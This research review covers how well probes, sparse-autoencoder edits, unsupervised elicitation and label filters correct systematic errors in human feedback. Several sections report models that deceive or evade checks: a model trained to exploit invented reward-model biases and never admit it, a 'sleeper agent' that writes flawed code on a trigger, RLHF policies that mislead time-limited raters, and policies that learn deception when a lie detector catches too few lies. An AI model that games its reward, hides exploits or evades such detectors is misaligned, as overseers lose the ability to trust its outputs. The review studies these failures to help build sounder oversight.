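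In another dataset, the task is to judge whether a computer program that passed its tests is correct. A function that should add two numbers might double the first one instead, and still pass because the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. No method beat the simple baselines. The model was also poor at predicting the tests and at learning the ground truth directly, so this failure may have little to do with the readouts.

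In the most instructive failure, the best probe stopped working when Roger and colleagues added a passage to the stories stating whether the auditor's checks would be inconsistent and whether there would be evidence of tampering. The probe had apparently learned to detect whether the auditor would find evidence, rather than whether tampering had happened. Burns and colleagues' student models similarly copied a supervisor's opinion when it was written into the question. The added passage is artificial because real plans rarely include this information, but a capable model might infer it.

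It's also unclear how much these probes relied on knowledge from pretraining. When the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters, the results barely changed, so the model had probably learned most of what it needed while being trained to predict the measurements. The examples were also fixed, so no policy was being trained to fool the probes.

### Labels that fit profession and gender equally well

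With the four datasets of faked outcomes, the developer can only hope that a probe will pick the right explanation of the labels. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) lets a person inspect the explanations and delete the wrong ones.

The task was to tell from a short biography whether someone was a professor or a nurse. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could fit the training labels perfectly by detecting either gender or profession. The researchers tested the classifier on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

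To see what the classifier used, they split the activations of a small language model, Pythia-70M, into parts that a person could interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a list of activations $x$ as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

$$x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b+\varepsilon(x)$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction called a feature, $f_i(x)$ is how active it is (zero for most features on any given text), $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the dictionary fails to capture. The researchers then estimated how much the classifier's loss $m$ would change if they set one feature to zero:

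$$m(x\mid f_i=0)-m(x)\;\approx\;-f_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

If a feature has an activity of 2 and the loss falls by 0.3 for each unit of activity, removing the feature should raise the loss by about 0.6. The gradient gives this estimate for many features at once. Marks and colleagues used a slower, more accurate version that evaluates the gradient at ten points between the feature's actual value and zero.

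They found 67 features that mattered. For each one, they read the passages that activated it most strongly and checked which words it made the model more likely to produce. They judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, such as features that promote female-associated words in women's biographies, and set those to zero.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
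|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on the balanced set instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier had mostly learned gender. After the edit, retraining on the same ambiguous labels made it perform as well as a classifier trained on a balanced set, whose labels separate gender from profession, except for a small shortfall in the worst group. The researchers also used the balanced set to pick the 55 features that contributed most to detecting gender. Removing those features gave the same 88.5% accuracy as the edit, so on this measure a person reading features did as well as a method that had the balanced labels.

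Marks and colleagues asked whether the same could work for human feedback, where "the overseer approves" and "the behaviour is good" may fit the labels equally well. The hurried raters are a promising case, because a developer who found that a reward depended on features for precise numbers and journal names could remove those features without checking any citations. Even for the shaving myth, the person editing the reward might only need to recognise a feature for claims that people often repeat and decide that it shouldn't count as evidence, without knowing the truth about hair.

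But the labels in this experiment were never wrong. They fit two explanations, so removing one left the other. Labels from people who believe a myth contradict the truth, so retraining on them would push the classifier back towards the myth through any remaining features. A gender feature is also unusually easy to recognise from the passages that activate it. A feature for popular belief might not have such an obvious trigger, and there might be no separate feature for truth that the classifier could use instead.

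The dictionary also misses part of the computation, since $\varepsilon(x)$ accounted for 1–15% of the variation in the activations. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) mapped the same kind of classifier with both a general autoencoder and a specialised one. Its maps still include uncaptured activity that affects the result and that a person can't inspect for bias.

### How many cheap labels is a good one worth?

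A developer with a fixed budget can buy many quick labels or a few careful ones. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) studies this choice when the aim is to draw out what a pretrained model already knows. If labeling mistakes are random, simple arithmetic shows roughly how many quick labels are worth one careful label.

As with Wilson and colleagues' flipped rewards, an independent chance $\varepsilon$ of a wrong label shrinks the signal by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$. The noise stays about the same if each label carries only a little information, and averaging reduces it only with the square root of the number of labels. Matching one clean label therefore takes about

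$$\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

quick ones. Suppose a quick label takes three minutes and a careful one takes half an hour. With 30% random errors, about six quick labels are worth one careful label, and they take 19 minutes instead of 30. With 40% errors it takes 25 quick labels, or 75 minutes. The careful label becomes the better buy once the error rate passes roughly 34%, which is a surprisingly high figure.

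No such exchange rate exists for systematic errors, because more labels from the same raters only repeat them.

Most budgets should probably include both quick and careful labels, since quick labels are useful for judging whether an answer solves the user's problem. Suppose the company spends 100 hours on 1,000 quick labels and 100 careful ones, and a fifth of the pairs include an invented citation. About 200 of the quick labels will then be wrong. If the company chooses pairs for careful checking at random, only about 20 of the careful labels will contradict the wrong ones. If it checks only pairs with suspicious citations, up to 100 will contradict them. Even then, a model trained on all 1,100 labels together would go on rewarding fabrications unless each careful label had more than twice the weight of a quick one. It would be better to fit a separate probe for fabrication to the careful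 labels alone and use the quick labels for everything else.

This assumes that the developer can buy careful labels for the relevant cases. If checkers can handle only easy questions, the drop in recovery from 89% to 75% in the quirky models is a more useful estimate of what the developer loses.

### Errors added late and errors learned early

The quirky models had finished pretraining before they were trained on Bob's answers, and fine-tuning changed them only slightly, through a small set of added weights. The easiest way to produce Bob's answers may have been to keep the calculation of the truth and change how the model used the result. That would explain why probes found the truth in the middle layers while later layers sometimes matched Bob's answers.

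Mallen and colleagues warn that their fine-tuning probably overwrote some of the model's natural workings, and that the two personas didn't have to compete for space with large amounts of other knowledge, as they would in pretraining. When they repeated the experiment with ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every weight, the best method's recovery fell from 76% to 69%. Recovery with a simpler probe, based on the difference between average activations, fell from 68% to 57%. So changing more of the model made the truth somewhat harder to recover. But even full fine-tuning on a few thousand questions is very different from pretraining on web pages that repeat a myth.

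Slocum and colleagues' implanted facts are closer to that, and their results suggest the opposite. When a model learned a falsehood from thousands of documents about the world, rather than as a way to answer Bob, a probe trained on general knowledge usually classified the falsehood as true. The two studies differ in many other ways, including their models and probes, but the contrast makes sense because training on a rule about Bob teaches a model what to say, while training on many documents also teaches it what to expect.

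If this is right, the objection that the fine-tuning was brief is much weaker for rater-pool errors than for shared ones. A model learns its raters' bad habits from labels after pretraining, just as the quirky models learned Bob's. The 75% figure is a reasonable, if optimistic, guide to what a probe with clean labels could recover for rater-pool errors, but it is of very little use for shared errors such as the one about shaving.

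A more recent test bed uses errors that closely resemble those of a rater pool. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) uses a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in a reward model and never to admit it. One such bias favors answers that give countries' populations in parentheses. Because the biases are fictional, an outsider who reads such an answer has little reason to suspect anything.

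Dietz and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights to make a model review its own answers honestly, and switched them on only after it had answered. None of the training examples contained the invented biases. The best version flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a bias and cleared 95.3% of those that didn't. An ordinary Llama model, reviewing the same answers, flagged 46.1% and cleared 98.3%. The modified model's written reviews often named the bias as well. If only 20 answers in 1,000 exploited a bias, the best version would flag about 19 of them and wrongly flag about 46 others.

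The extra weights in the best version also reprocessed the answer before reviewing it. Its success therefore shows that the model's weights contained knowledge of the biases, but not that the activations that produced the answer did. Versions that read those original activations were right 85% and 87% of the time overall, compared with 72% for the outside model. The researchers trained each version only once and reported the best of several review prompts, which may slightly inflate the results.

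This result is encouraging for a company that wants to know whether its model has learned to exploit the raters. But this model had learned that the biases were biases. A model that had learned the shaving myth as fact would have no knowledge of the error to reveal. Developers had also planted these errors in an already trained model, so the test bed doesn't show what happens to errors learned in pretraining.

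Researchers could test the effect of timing directly by training small models from scratch on identical documents and varying only when the false ones appear. The false documents would be spread throughout training for one model and come only at the end for the other. If a probe trained on the same clean labels recovered the truth equally well from both models, results from fine-tuned test beds would be much more credible as evidence about myths. If the probe worked only on the model with the late false documents, those results would apply mainly to what models learn from raters.

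## Experiments with human raters who make known mistakes

Mallen and colleagues knew exactly where "Bob" would go wrong because they had written his rules. With real raters, researchers have to measure the mistakes by comparing the raters' verdicts with more carefully established answers.

### What a confident tone hides

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, and a different group marked which of ten kinds of error it contained. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual mistakes and misstatements of information from the request lowered it much less.

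That could mean people care little about facts, or that they miss the errors. To see how tone affects what people notice, the researchers had models write 1,500 more answers, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative in some and cautious and unsure in others. The instructions might also change how many mistakes the models made, so the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves.

The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found. The gap was wider for authoritative answers and narrower for cautious ones. The crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the cautious answers contained fewer, apparently because they were shorter and claimed less.

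Suppose that 30% of confident answers and 30% of hesitant ones contain an error, and that raters notice 40% of the errors in the confident answers and 60% in the hesitant ones. The raters will then mark errors in 12% of confident answers and 18% of hesitant ones. A reward model fitted to those labels will learn to treat confidence as a sign of accuracy, although the two kinds of answer are equally accurate.

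Hosking and colleagues combined several people's verdicts on each answer, and the bias remained, as one would expect of an error shared across the rater pool. First impressions may cause another such error. When the researchers paired an answer with the wrong request, raters correctly marked it as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors, even though the facts hadn't changed.

The overall scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), but this is weaker evidence of bias, since better answers may also be more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, also sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same level of quality, but the models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show much about RLHF. The "expert" labels came from the researchers themselves, who had a hypothesis about the results.

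Clean labels meant to correct for tone, in a probe or a reward model, should include confident falsehoods and hesitant truths.

### Approval rose and accuracy didn't

Hosking and colleagues used instructions to change the tone, but a model might also learn during training, without being instructed, what raters fail to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning.

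In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging. The ground truth for the reading task came from people who had read the passages without a time limit. For the programming task, it came from an average of 34 tests per problem.

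For reading, the researchers trained the model against two reward models, a task-specific one fitted to people's verdicts on similar arguments and a general one fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests each. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one rater and another. Actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts, so it predicted them less well than the imitation of the raters' method did, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument about ratings.

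Training barely changed how often the answers were correct, but it changed the verdicts a good deal:

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

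With the task-specific reward, raters ended up doing worse than they would have done by tossing a coin.

The last row matters most for anyone hoping to correct the labels by adding raters. If every wrong answer were equally convincing and raters judged independently, a majority of five would accept 33% of the wrong answers before training with the task-specific reward, compared with 41% for a single rater. After training, the majority would accept more wrong answers than a single rater, 77% compared with 65%.

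Raters used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors after training, so the change wasn't due to a few gullible people either. When the researchers used the ground truth as the reward instead, correctness improved and the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward was responsible, but the flaw was larger than the paper had described.

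### A model that never read the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found problems in the code while trying to build on these experiments. In the reading task, neither reward model received the passage, so neither could identify the right answer. The policy received only the beginning of the passage, which GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated as too little to answer the question in 88.6% of the training examples. The policy therefore usually lacked the information to identify the right answer, so it couldn't raise its reward by being right more often.

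The researchers then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave the full passage to both the reward model and the policy. This required a newer Llama model that could read longer texts, and they also had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Some of the original result therefore depended on the older model or how they had prompted it.

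The original researchers replied that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates real raters, who don't have time to check long documents. This is a fair defence of the reward model, since the company whose raters never look up the supplement trial also gets labels that don't depend on whether the trial exists. The reply is a poor defence of shortening the policy's passages, though. The researchers said that such cuts are common where computing power is limited, but a company is unlikely to train a model on questions the model can't answer.

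Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so the measurements of rater error still stand. People with three minutes and the full passage did accept more wrong answers from the trained model. How often normal training would produce such a model is now in doubt. The programming result is less affected. The code also cut off about 35% of the programming prompts, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if the flaws they found in that setting explained most of the effect.

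In their repeat experiment, a reward model based on ordinary human preferences improved accuracy by 23 points once it and the policy had access to the evidence. If raters make mistakes because they lack information, supplying that information may be simpler than reading activations.

### A probe that caught planted flaws and missed ordinary ones

A probe might still detect a problem when people accept wrong programs. In earlier work by other researchers, a simple probe achieved an AUROC of 0.993 at detecting flawed programs from a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write such programs whenever a certain trigger appeared.

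That probe required almost no labelled data. Its direction was the difference between the model's activations for two opposite answers to a question about the model, such as whether it was a helpful AI. The probe measured how far the activations for a program lay along that direction. Wen, Zhong and colleagues replaced the direction with a small neural network, tried many settings and reported the best result. Their version still worked on the sleeper agent, but it did little better than guessing on the model they had trained with RLHF.

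The sleeper agent is an easier target for a probe because a trigger determines whether it writes flawed programs, so its activations have to differ depending on whether the trigger is present. A model that has only learned to pass two easy tests has no such trigger. It may write a wrong program without representing it as wrong anywhere in its activations, in which case a probe cannot detect the error.

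But this experiment can't establish that the information was absent. The researchers didn't report fitting a probe to programs correctly labelled as right or wrong, as Roger and colleagues did to check what a model could do. Questions about being a helpful AI may be poor training for judging code.

The result is still a reason to be cautious about test beds with planted errors. A probe's success on a model that has learned to answer as Alice or Bob may partly depend on how sharply the training separated the two. A developer who wants to catch an ordinary policy's mistakes should test the probe on those mistakes.

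### Labels from the crowd and from the model

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) trained a model on labels derived from its own knowledge, which neither study of raters did. Their study is therefore the closest to a direct comparison of crowd labels, clean labels and the model's own. Their method searches for a set of labels that are mutually predictable, meaning that a pretrained model gives each label a high probability when shown all the other labelled examples. It starts from a few random labels, then adds or revises one at a time while enforcing simple rules, for example that two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be correct.

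The researchers then trained or prompted the model with those labels and compared it with the same model given labels from other sources. The method uses the model's output probabilities rather than its activations, so it isn't a probe, but it also tests whether a model can supervise itself better than its raters can.

| Task | With supplied labels | With GPT-4o's labels | With the model's own labels |
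|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 78.1% (clean) | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Judging answers to TruthfulQA | 92.0% (clean) | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 65.5% (crowd) | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% (clean) | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The model's own labels came within about a point of clean labels wherever the two can be compared in the table. They also did far better than Contrast Consistent Search, which reached 67% on maths, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on helpfulness, even with the best layer chosen for each task.

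The paper's summary claims an advantage over crowd labels across the first three tasks together, but only the helpfulness task had crowd labels. On TruthfulQA, the comparison was with the benchmark's reference answers. Crowd raters would presumably have got some of those questions wrong in the way the public does, so training a model on their labels would have been the most direct test of a shared error, but the experiment didn't include this.

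### Where the crowd labels came from

The crowd labels for helpfulness came from an existing dataset in which one person judged each pair of answers, while the test labels came from a majority vote of four people. The 2.5-point gain from the model's own labels could therefore come from avoiding individual raters' mistakes, even if those labels are no better on pairs where most people make the same mistake.

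They couldn't have scored higher for such an advantage anyway, because the test counted the voters' preference as correct even where the voters shared a mistake. The best-known result of the contest is therefore about errors specific to individuals.

The blog task has an independent ground truth, the bloggers' own statements of their gender. Five hired annotators were right 60% of the time on a test sample, while the model reached about 80% with its own labels, so it did outperform people. But the human labels used for training were a weak baseline, because they covered only 48 examples and were right 53.8% of the time. If the mistakes were random, it would take more than 170 labels of that quality to match one clean label.

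The annotators' mistakes may not have been random, since people guessing an author's gender probably rely on similar stereotypes. The researchers report that the labels were logically consistent, but not whether the five annotators mislabeled the same posts. The result therefore shows that the model had information the annotators lacked, but we can't tell whether the errors it corrected were random or systematic.

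A further experiment compared the model's labels with clean labels that the researchers had corrupted at random until they were equally inaccurate. The model's own labels worked much better. Random errors should largely average out over a large training set, but the researchers put the labelled examples in the prompt, which left far fewer to average over. The model may also have made mistakes that it would have made even after seeing clean labels. Those mistakes would not lower its score relative to the clean-label score, so they would not show up in this comparison.

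### Coherent labels and popular myths

The TruthfulQA result is the most encouraging one for shared errors. Without external labels, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly classified 90.9% of answers about misconceptions, compared with about 60% when asked directly. This required neither the model's activations nor a person who knew the correct answers.

Llama's pretraining data may have included the test's questions and answers, which is also a concern for other recent scores on this test. One of the researchers' arguments against this is that Llama's direct answers were close to guessing. This is weak evidence, because their main finding is that a model can have knowledge its direct answers don't show, and that would include any test answers it had memorized.

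It is also unclear why the labels matched the truth rather than popular belief, since a set of labels that marks every myth as true is mutually predictable too. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that choosing coherent labels protects against overfitting because it favours whatever is simplest to describe given what the pretrained model has learned. By that argument, a myth repeated often enough in the training text might be as simple to describe as its correction.

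Something other than coherence may explain the results. The prompt asked whether each claim was true, and one person who replicated the method suggested in the paper's online discussion that such wording and the consistency rules mattered more than mutual predictability. Another commenter, who was supervising follow-up experiments, also became more sceptical that mutual predictability explained the results, and wanted the method tested where a model can predict very well what people want to hear but has evidence that something else is true. None of the tasks in the table was designed to separate what people want to hear from what the evidence supports. In later stress tests by Canavan and colleagues, similar methods did badly when another feature was more prominent than the truth.

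Wen, Ankner and colleagues describe a simpler failure themselves. They imagined a developer who likes poems about the sun, built pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and asked the model which was better. Its self-generated labels matched the developer's taste no better than chance, because the model's judgments of poem quality don't depend on mentions of the sun. The researchers say the concept the developer cared about wasn't salient to the model.

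We wouldn't expect a method without labels to infer private preferences. The harder case for the supplement company is a concept that the model has but doesn't prioritize. When asked which answer is better supported, a model might judge by which has more citations instead of which has citations that exist, and its labels would still be consistent with one another.

### When the human labels are good

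The same researchers also tried the method on Anthropic's chat models, comparing it with human labels from a professional process instead of a crowd. In the first version of the paper, a reward model trained without human labels scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, while one trained with them scored 72.2%. An assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained on the unsupervised reward won 60% of comparisons with its human-supervised counterpart.

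The revised paper used the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, and the advantage disappeared. The two assistants did equally well on average, though the unsupervised one was better at chat and safety and worse at maths and coding. When both reward models used 5,000 pairs of answers, the one with human labels was more accurate overall. It reached 66% accuracy on two difficult parts of RewardBench, where most of the reward models scored close to chance. The unsupervised reward model was ahead by 6% when the other model had only 512 human labels.

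The stronger model learned something from good human labels that it didn't learn from its own, although a stronger model might be expected to need people less. Wen, Ankner and colleagues still expect unsupervised methods to win on tasks where future models far exceed people, which is reasonable if the human labels for those tasks are like the ones for the blog posts. For now, the choice seems to depend on the quality of the available human labels and on how many a developer can afford.

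Another Anthropic reward model scored both assistants' answers. Human preferences probably shaped that model, and if so, it may reward the same confident tone that misled the crowdworkers in 2023. A higher chat score could then reflect a more pleasing answer rather than a better one.

The programming study would suit this comparison better because it includes programs, verdicts from raters who worked under a time limit, and a full set of tests to establish which programs are correct. Researchers could have a capable model label the programs by mutual predictability, fit a probe to a few hundred correctly labelled programs, and train a conventional reward model on the same few hundred. They could then compare each method's accuracy on the incorrect programs that the raters accepted, counting against it any correct programs that it rejects but the raters accepted.

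## Using internal readings to find wrong labels

One proposal is to keep the existing human labels and use a model's internals only to find likely mistakes, which can then be dropped or rechecked. This is a middle option between training on all the labels and replacing them with a model's own judgment. The raters still supply most of the reward, including their opinion of whether an answer was useful.

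### What a filter removes and what it leaves

Suppose a company has 100,000 labels, 10% of which are wrong, and a detector with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. The detector flags 8,000 of the 10,000 wrong labels and 4,500 of the 90,000 correct ones, for a total of 12,500. It misses the other 2,000 wrong labels.

If the company drops every flagged label, it has 87,500 left, of which 2.3% are wrong. If it rechecks the flagged labels and corrects the wrong ones, it keeps all 100,000, of which 2% are wrong. At half an hour per label, rechecking them takes 6,250 hours, compared with 50,000 for the whole set. Rechecking 12,500 randomly chosen labels would find only about 1,250 mistakes.

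If the remaining 2,000 errors are unrelated, they do little harm, because they weaken the training signal by about 5% and a reward model averages them out. They do much more harm if they share a pattern.

For example, suppose 2,500 of the pairs contain one answer that cites an invented trial and one that admits the evidence is thin. Hurried raters preferred the invention in 2,000 of these pairs. The other 8,000 wrong labels are slips, scattered across the rest of the data. A detector that catches every slip and no fabrication has the same 80% true positive rate as one that catches 80% of each, but the results are very different:

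| Wrong labels the detector catches | Pairs with an invented trial that still favour it, after dropping | After rechecking |
|---|---|---|
| All slips, no fabrications | 81% | 80% |
| 80% of slips, 80% of fabrications | 46% | 16% |

In all four cases, at most 2.3% of the company's labels are wrong overall. But in the top row, the reward model learns to favour invented trials just as it did before, and the policy learns to produce them. The bottom row also shows that rechecking is better than dropping, because correcting a wrong label adds an example that counts against invented trials instead of only removing one that favours them.

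Detectors that learn from the raters' labels are likely to do badly on this kind of error. Cleanlab, a standard tool for finding label errors, compares each label with the predictions of a model fitted to other labels in the same set. Raters favoured the invented trial four times out of five, so the fitted model would predict that preference and Cleanlab would flag the 500 correct labels.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) ran Cleanlab on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human preferences, and flagged 39% of 321,600 pairs. That share is not an estimate of the raters' error rate. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), a linear probe on a model's activations picked the preferred reply in about 61% of held-out pairs from the same dataset. Flagging every label that contradicted the probe would also flag about 39%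 of those pairs, but many of the flags would come from a weak probe or a difference in taste.

A detector for systematic errors therefore needs some clean labels, and so does the recheck. Asking the original raters to confirm their labels may achieve very little. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped some of the preferences people had expressed between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Language models acting as judges aren't a reliable substitute, because they missed over half of the swaps when their earlier reasoning was removed from the prompt, compared with almost none when it was included. Reviewers should probably judge the answers without seeing the original label.

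The reward model's scores won't reveal the problem either. When Wu corrupted half of the labels, the answer with the highest reward was no better than one picked at random, yet its score kept rising as the reward model chose from more answers.

### Reading the labeller's own activations

When the labeller is a small language model, a developer can look for signs of error in the activations that produced the label. Uzunoğlu and colleagues do this with a trust function, a small neural network that estimates the chance that a label is correct. It takes as input the labeller's last-layer activations at the final token of its answer. The developer trains the network on questions with known answers, uses it to score the labeller's answers to new questions, and trains the student model on only the highest-scoring labels.

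For world knowledge, the researchers trained the network on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and applied it to five other multiple-choice tests. With Qwen3-0.6B as the supervisor, the AUROC averaged 0.92, and about 98% of the kept labels were correct, a share the paper calls purity. With OLMo2-1B, the AUROC was 0.89 and the purity 93%.

OLMo2-1B supervised the 13-billion-parameter OLMo student. With randomly chosen weak labels, the student gained only 12.2% of the training benefit. Filtering the labels raised that share to 95.9% and the student's accuracy to 80.9%, almost the level it reached with ground truth.

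The trust function may have learned the correct answers to some of the questions whose labels it later scored, which would inflate these results. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report a training set of the same size as MMLU's, about 100,000 questions, and MMLU's includes material from older tests such as ARC and OpenBookQA, which supply three of the five test sets. With the OLMo supervisor, the trust function's AUROC was at least 0.996 on those three sets, but only 0.781 and 0.689 on the other two. The researchers attribute the high average to the large amount of training data, which may also be part of the explanation.

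Chess is a cleaner test because the trust function was trained on different puzzles from the ones it scored. Its AUROC was still 0.91 with the Qwen supervisor and 0.93 with OLMo. The largest Qwen student solved 44.1% of new puzzles after training on filtered labels, compared with 38.1% after training on random weak labels and 39.9% after training on ground truth. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo student improved much less, from 38.3% to 41.5%, far below the 54.5% it reached with ground truth.

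Imperfect labels could beat correct ones partly because the filter also changes which puzzles the student sees, and it tends to keep easier ones. When the researchers kept the same puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official answers, the largest Qwen student solved 43.6%, so most of the benefit came from the choice of puzzles. Easiness alone doesn't explain this benefit, since a random selection with the same range of difficulty gave only 35.9%. Also, some of the moves the dataset counted as wrong were good alternatives, according to the chess engine Stockfish.

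When the labels come from hurried raters, a filter that tends to keep easy cases might drop many of the hard questions the raters got wrong. The student would then learn nothing about those questions from the labels.

Trust functions also worked poorly when the format changed. One trained on chess and applied to multiple-choice questions had an AUROC of 0.556, hardly better than guessing. So a detector trained on one kind of question may not find wrong labels on another, even when the same model produced both sets of labels.

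A small set of clean labels from the new task can show whether the filter is working. If $n$ checked labels pass the filter and a share $\hat r$ of them are wrong, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true share of wrong labels is no more than

$$\hat r+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For instance, if 5 of 250 randomly checked labels are wrong, the company can be 95% confident that at most 9.7% of the labels it kept are wrong. This guarantee is for a threshold chosen in advance, and trying many thresholds weakens it. It also covers only the average error rate across all the kept labels, so the company's 87,500 remaining labels would easily pass such a check even if most of those about invented trials were wrong.

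### When the labeller is a person

Human raters have no hidden states for a developer to read. The nearest equivalents are outward signs, such as how long a rater took, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that public preference datasets typically contain only the prompt, the answers and the label.

The developer therefore has to read the strong model's activations instead. A supervisor model's hidden state can show how it arrived at a label, including whether it was guessing. The strong model had no part in a human rater's decision, so its activations can only provide a second opinion about the answer. That opinion is useful if the model represents the invented trial as unfamiliar. For the shaving myth, the model's representation may contain the same error as the rater's label, and the detector would then pass the wrong label with high confidence. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave human labels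 to future work.

Filtering labels by agreement between labellers doesn't require activations. Chan and colleagues kept only the reasoning steps on which their automated judges strongly agreed, about 62% of the labels, and did almost as well as with all of them. But such a filter would also keep the hurried raters' verdicts on the invented trial, which are the labels the company most needs to correct.

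### A lie detector that calls for a careful review

Cundy and Gleave tested training a policy on labels from a detector that reads a language model's activations. Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a technical fault has caused an app to recommend unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

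An answer counts as deceptive if it contradicts information in the prompt. The prompt therefore contains the correct answer, and the detector doesn't need to draw on what the model learned about the world in pretraining. These lies resemble the errors a pool of raters makes, since a labeller who checked would notice them.

The researchers gave the correct labels for 5% of the examples to a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B, and then used the probe to help label another 90%. If the probe flags an answer as a lie, a careful labeller reviews it and strongly prefers the truthful answer. If the probe misses the lie, a hurried labeller usually prefers the lie. The simulated labellers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with a reward of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie:

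$$P(\text{undetected lie preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1}}\approx 73\%,\qquad P(\text{detected lie preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{2}}\approx 12\%$$

The paper prints 5% for the second figure, but that would require a three-point gap between the rewards for the truth and a detected lie, and its stated rewards differ by only two. The discrepancy makes little difference here. If the probe catches 70% of lies, the labellers prefer the lie in about 30% of pairs using the correct value and 25% using the printed one.

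With a detection rate of $t$, the average reward for a lie is

$$2(1-t)-t=2-3t$$

The average reward for a lie is higher than the reward for the truth only if the detection rate $t$ is below one third. At a detection rate of 70%, the average reward is −0.1 for a lie and 1 for the truth. Even a mediocre detector therefore seems enough to make honesty the better policy.

### Why the average was misleading

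The result depended on how the researchers trained the policy. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy writes several answers to each prompt (eight in this experiment), and a reward model fitted to the labels scores them. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely, with the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

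Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the labelled pairs without a separate reward model, and the policy writes no answers of its own during training. It minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the model it started from, and $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected answers. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to $\pi_0$. The loss falls when the policy makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under $\pi_0$.

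The policies trained with GRPO were mostly honest when the detector caught over 90% of lies. When it caught less than roughly 70% to 75%, their deception rates were above 85%. This threshold is approximate and is nearer 60% in one part of the paper. With DPO, deception rose gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. The table shows three policies that Cundy and Gleave examined closely, along with the original Llama model.

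| Training | Detection rate during labelling | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |
| None (original Llama) | – | 22% |

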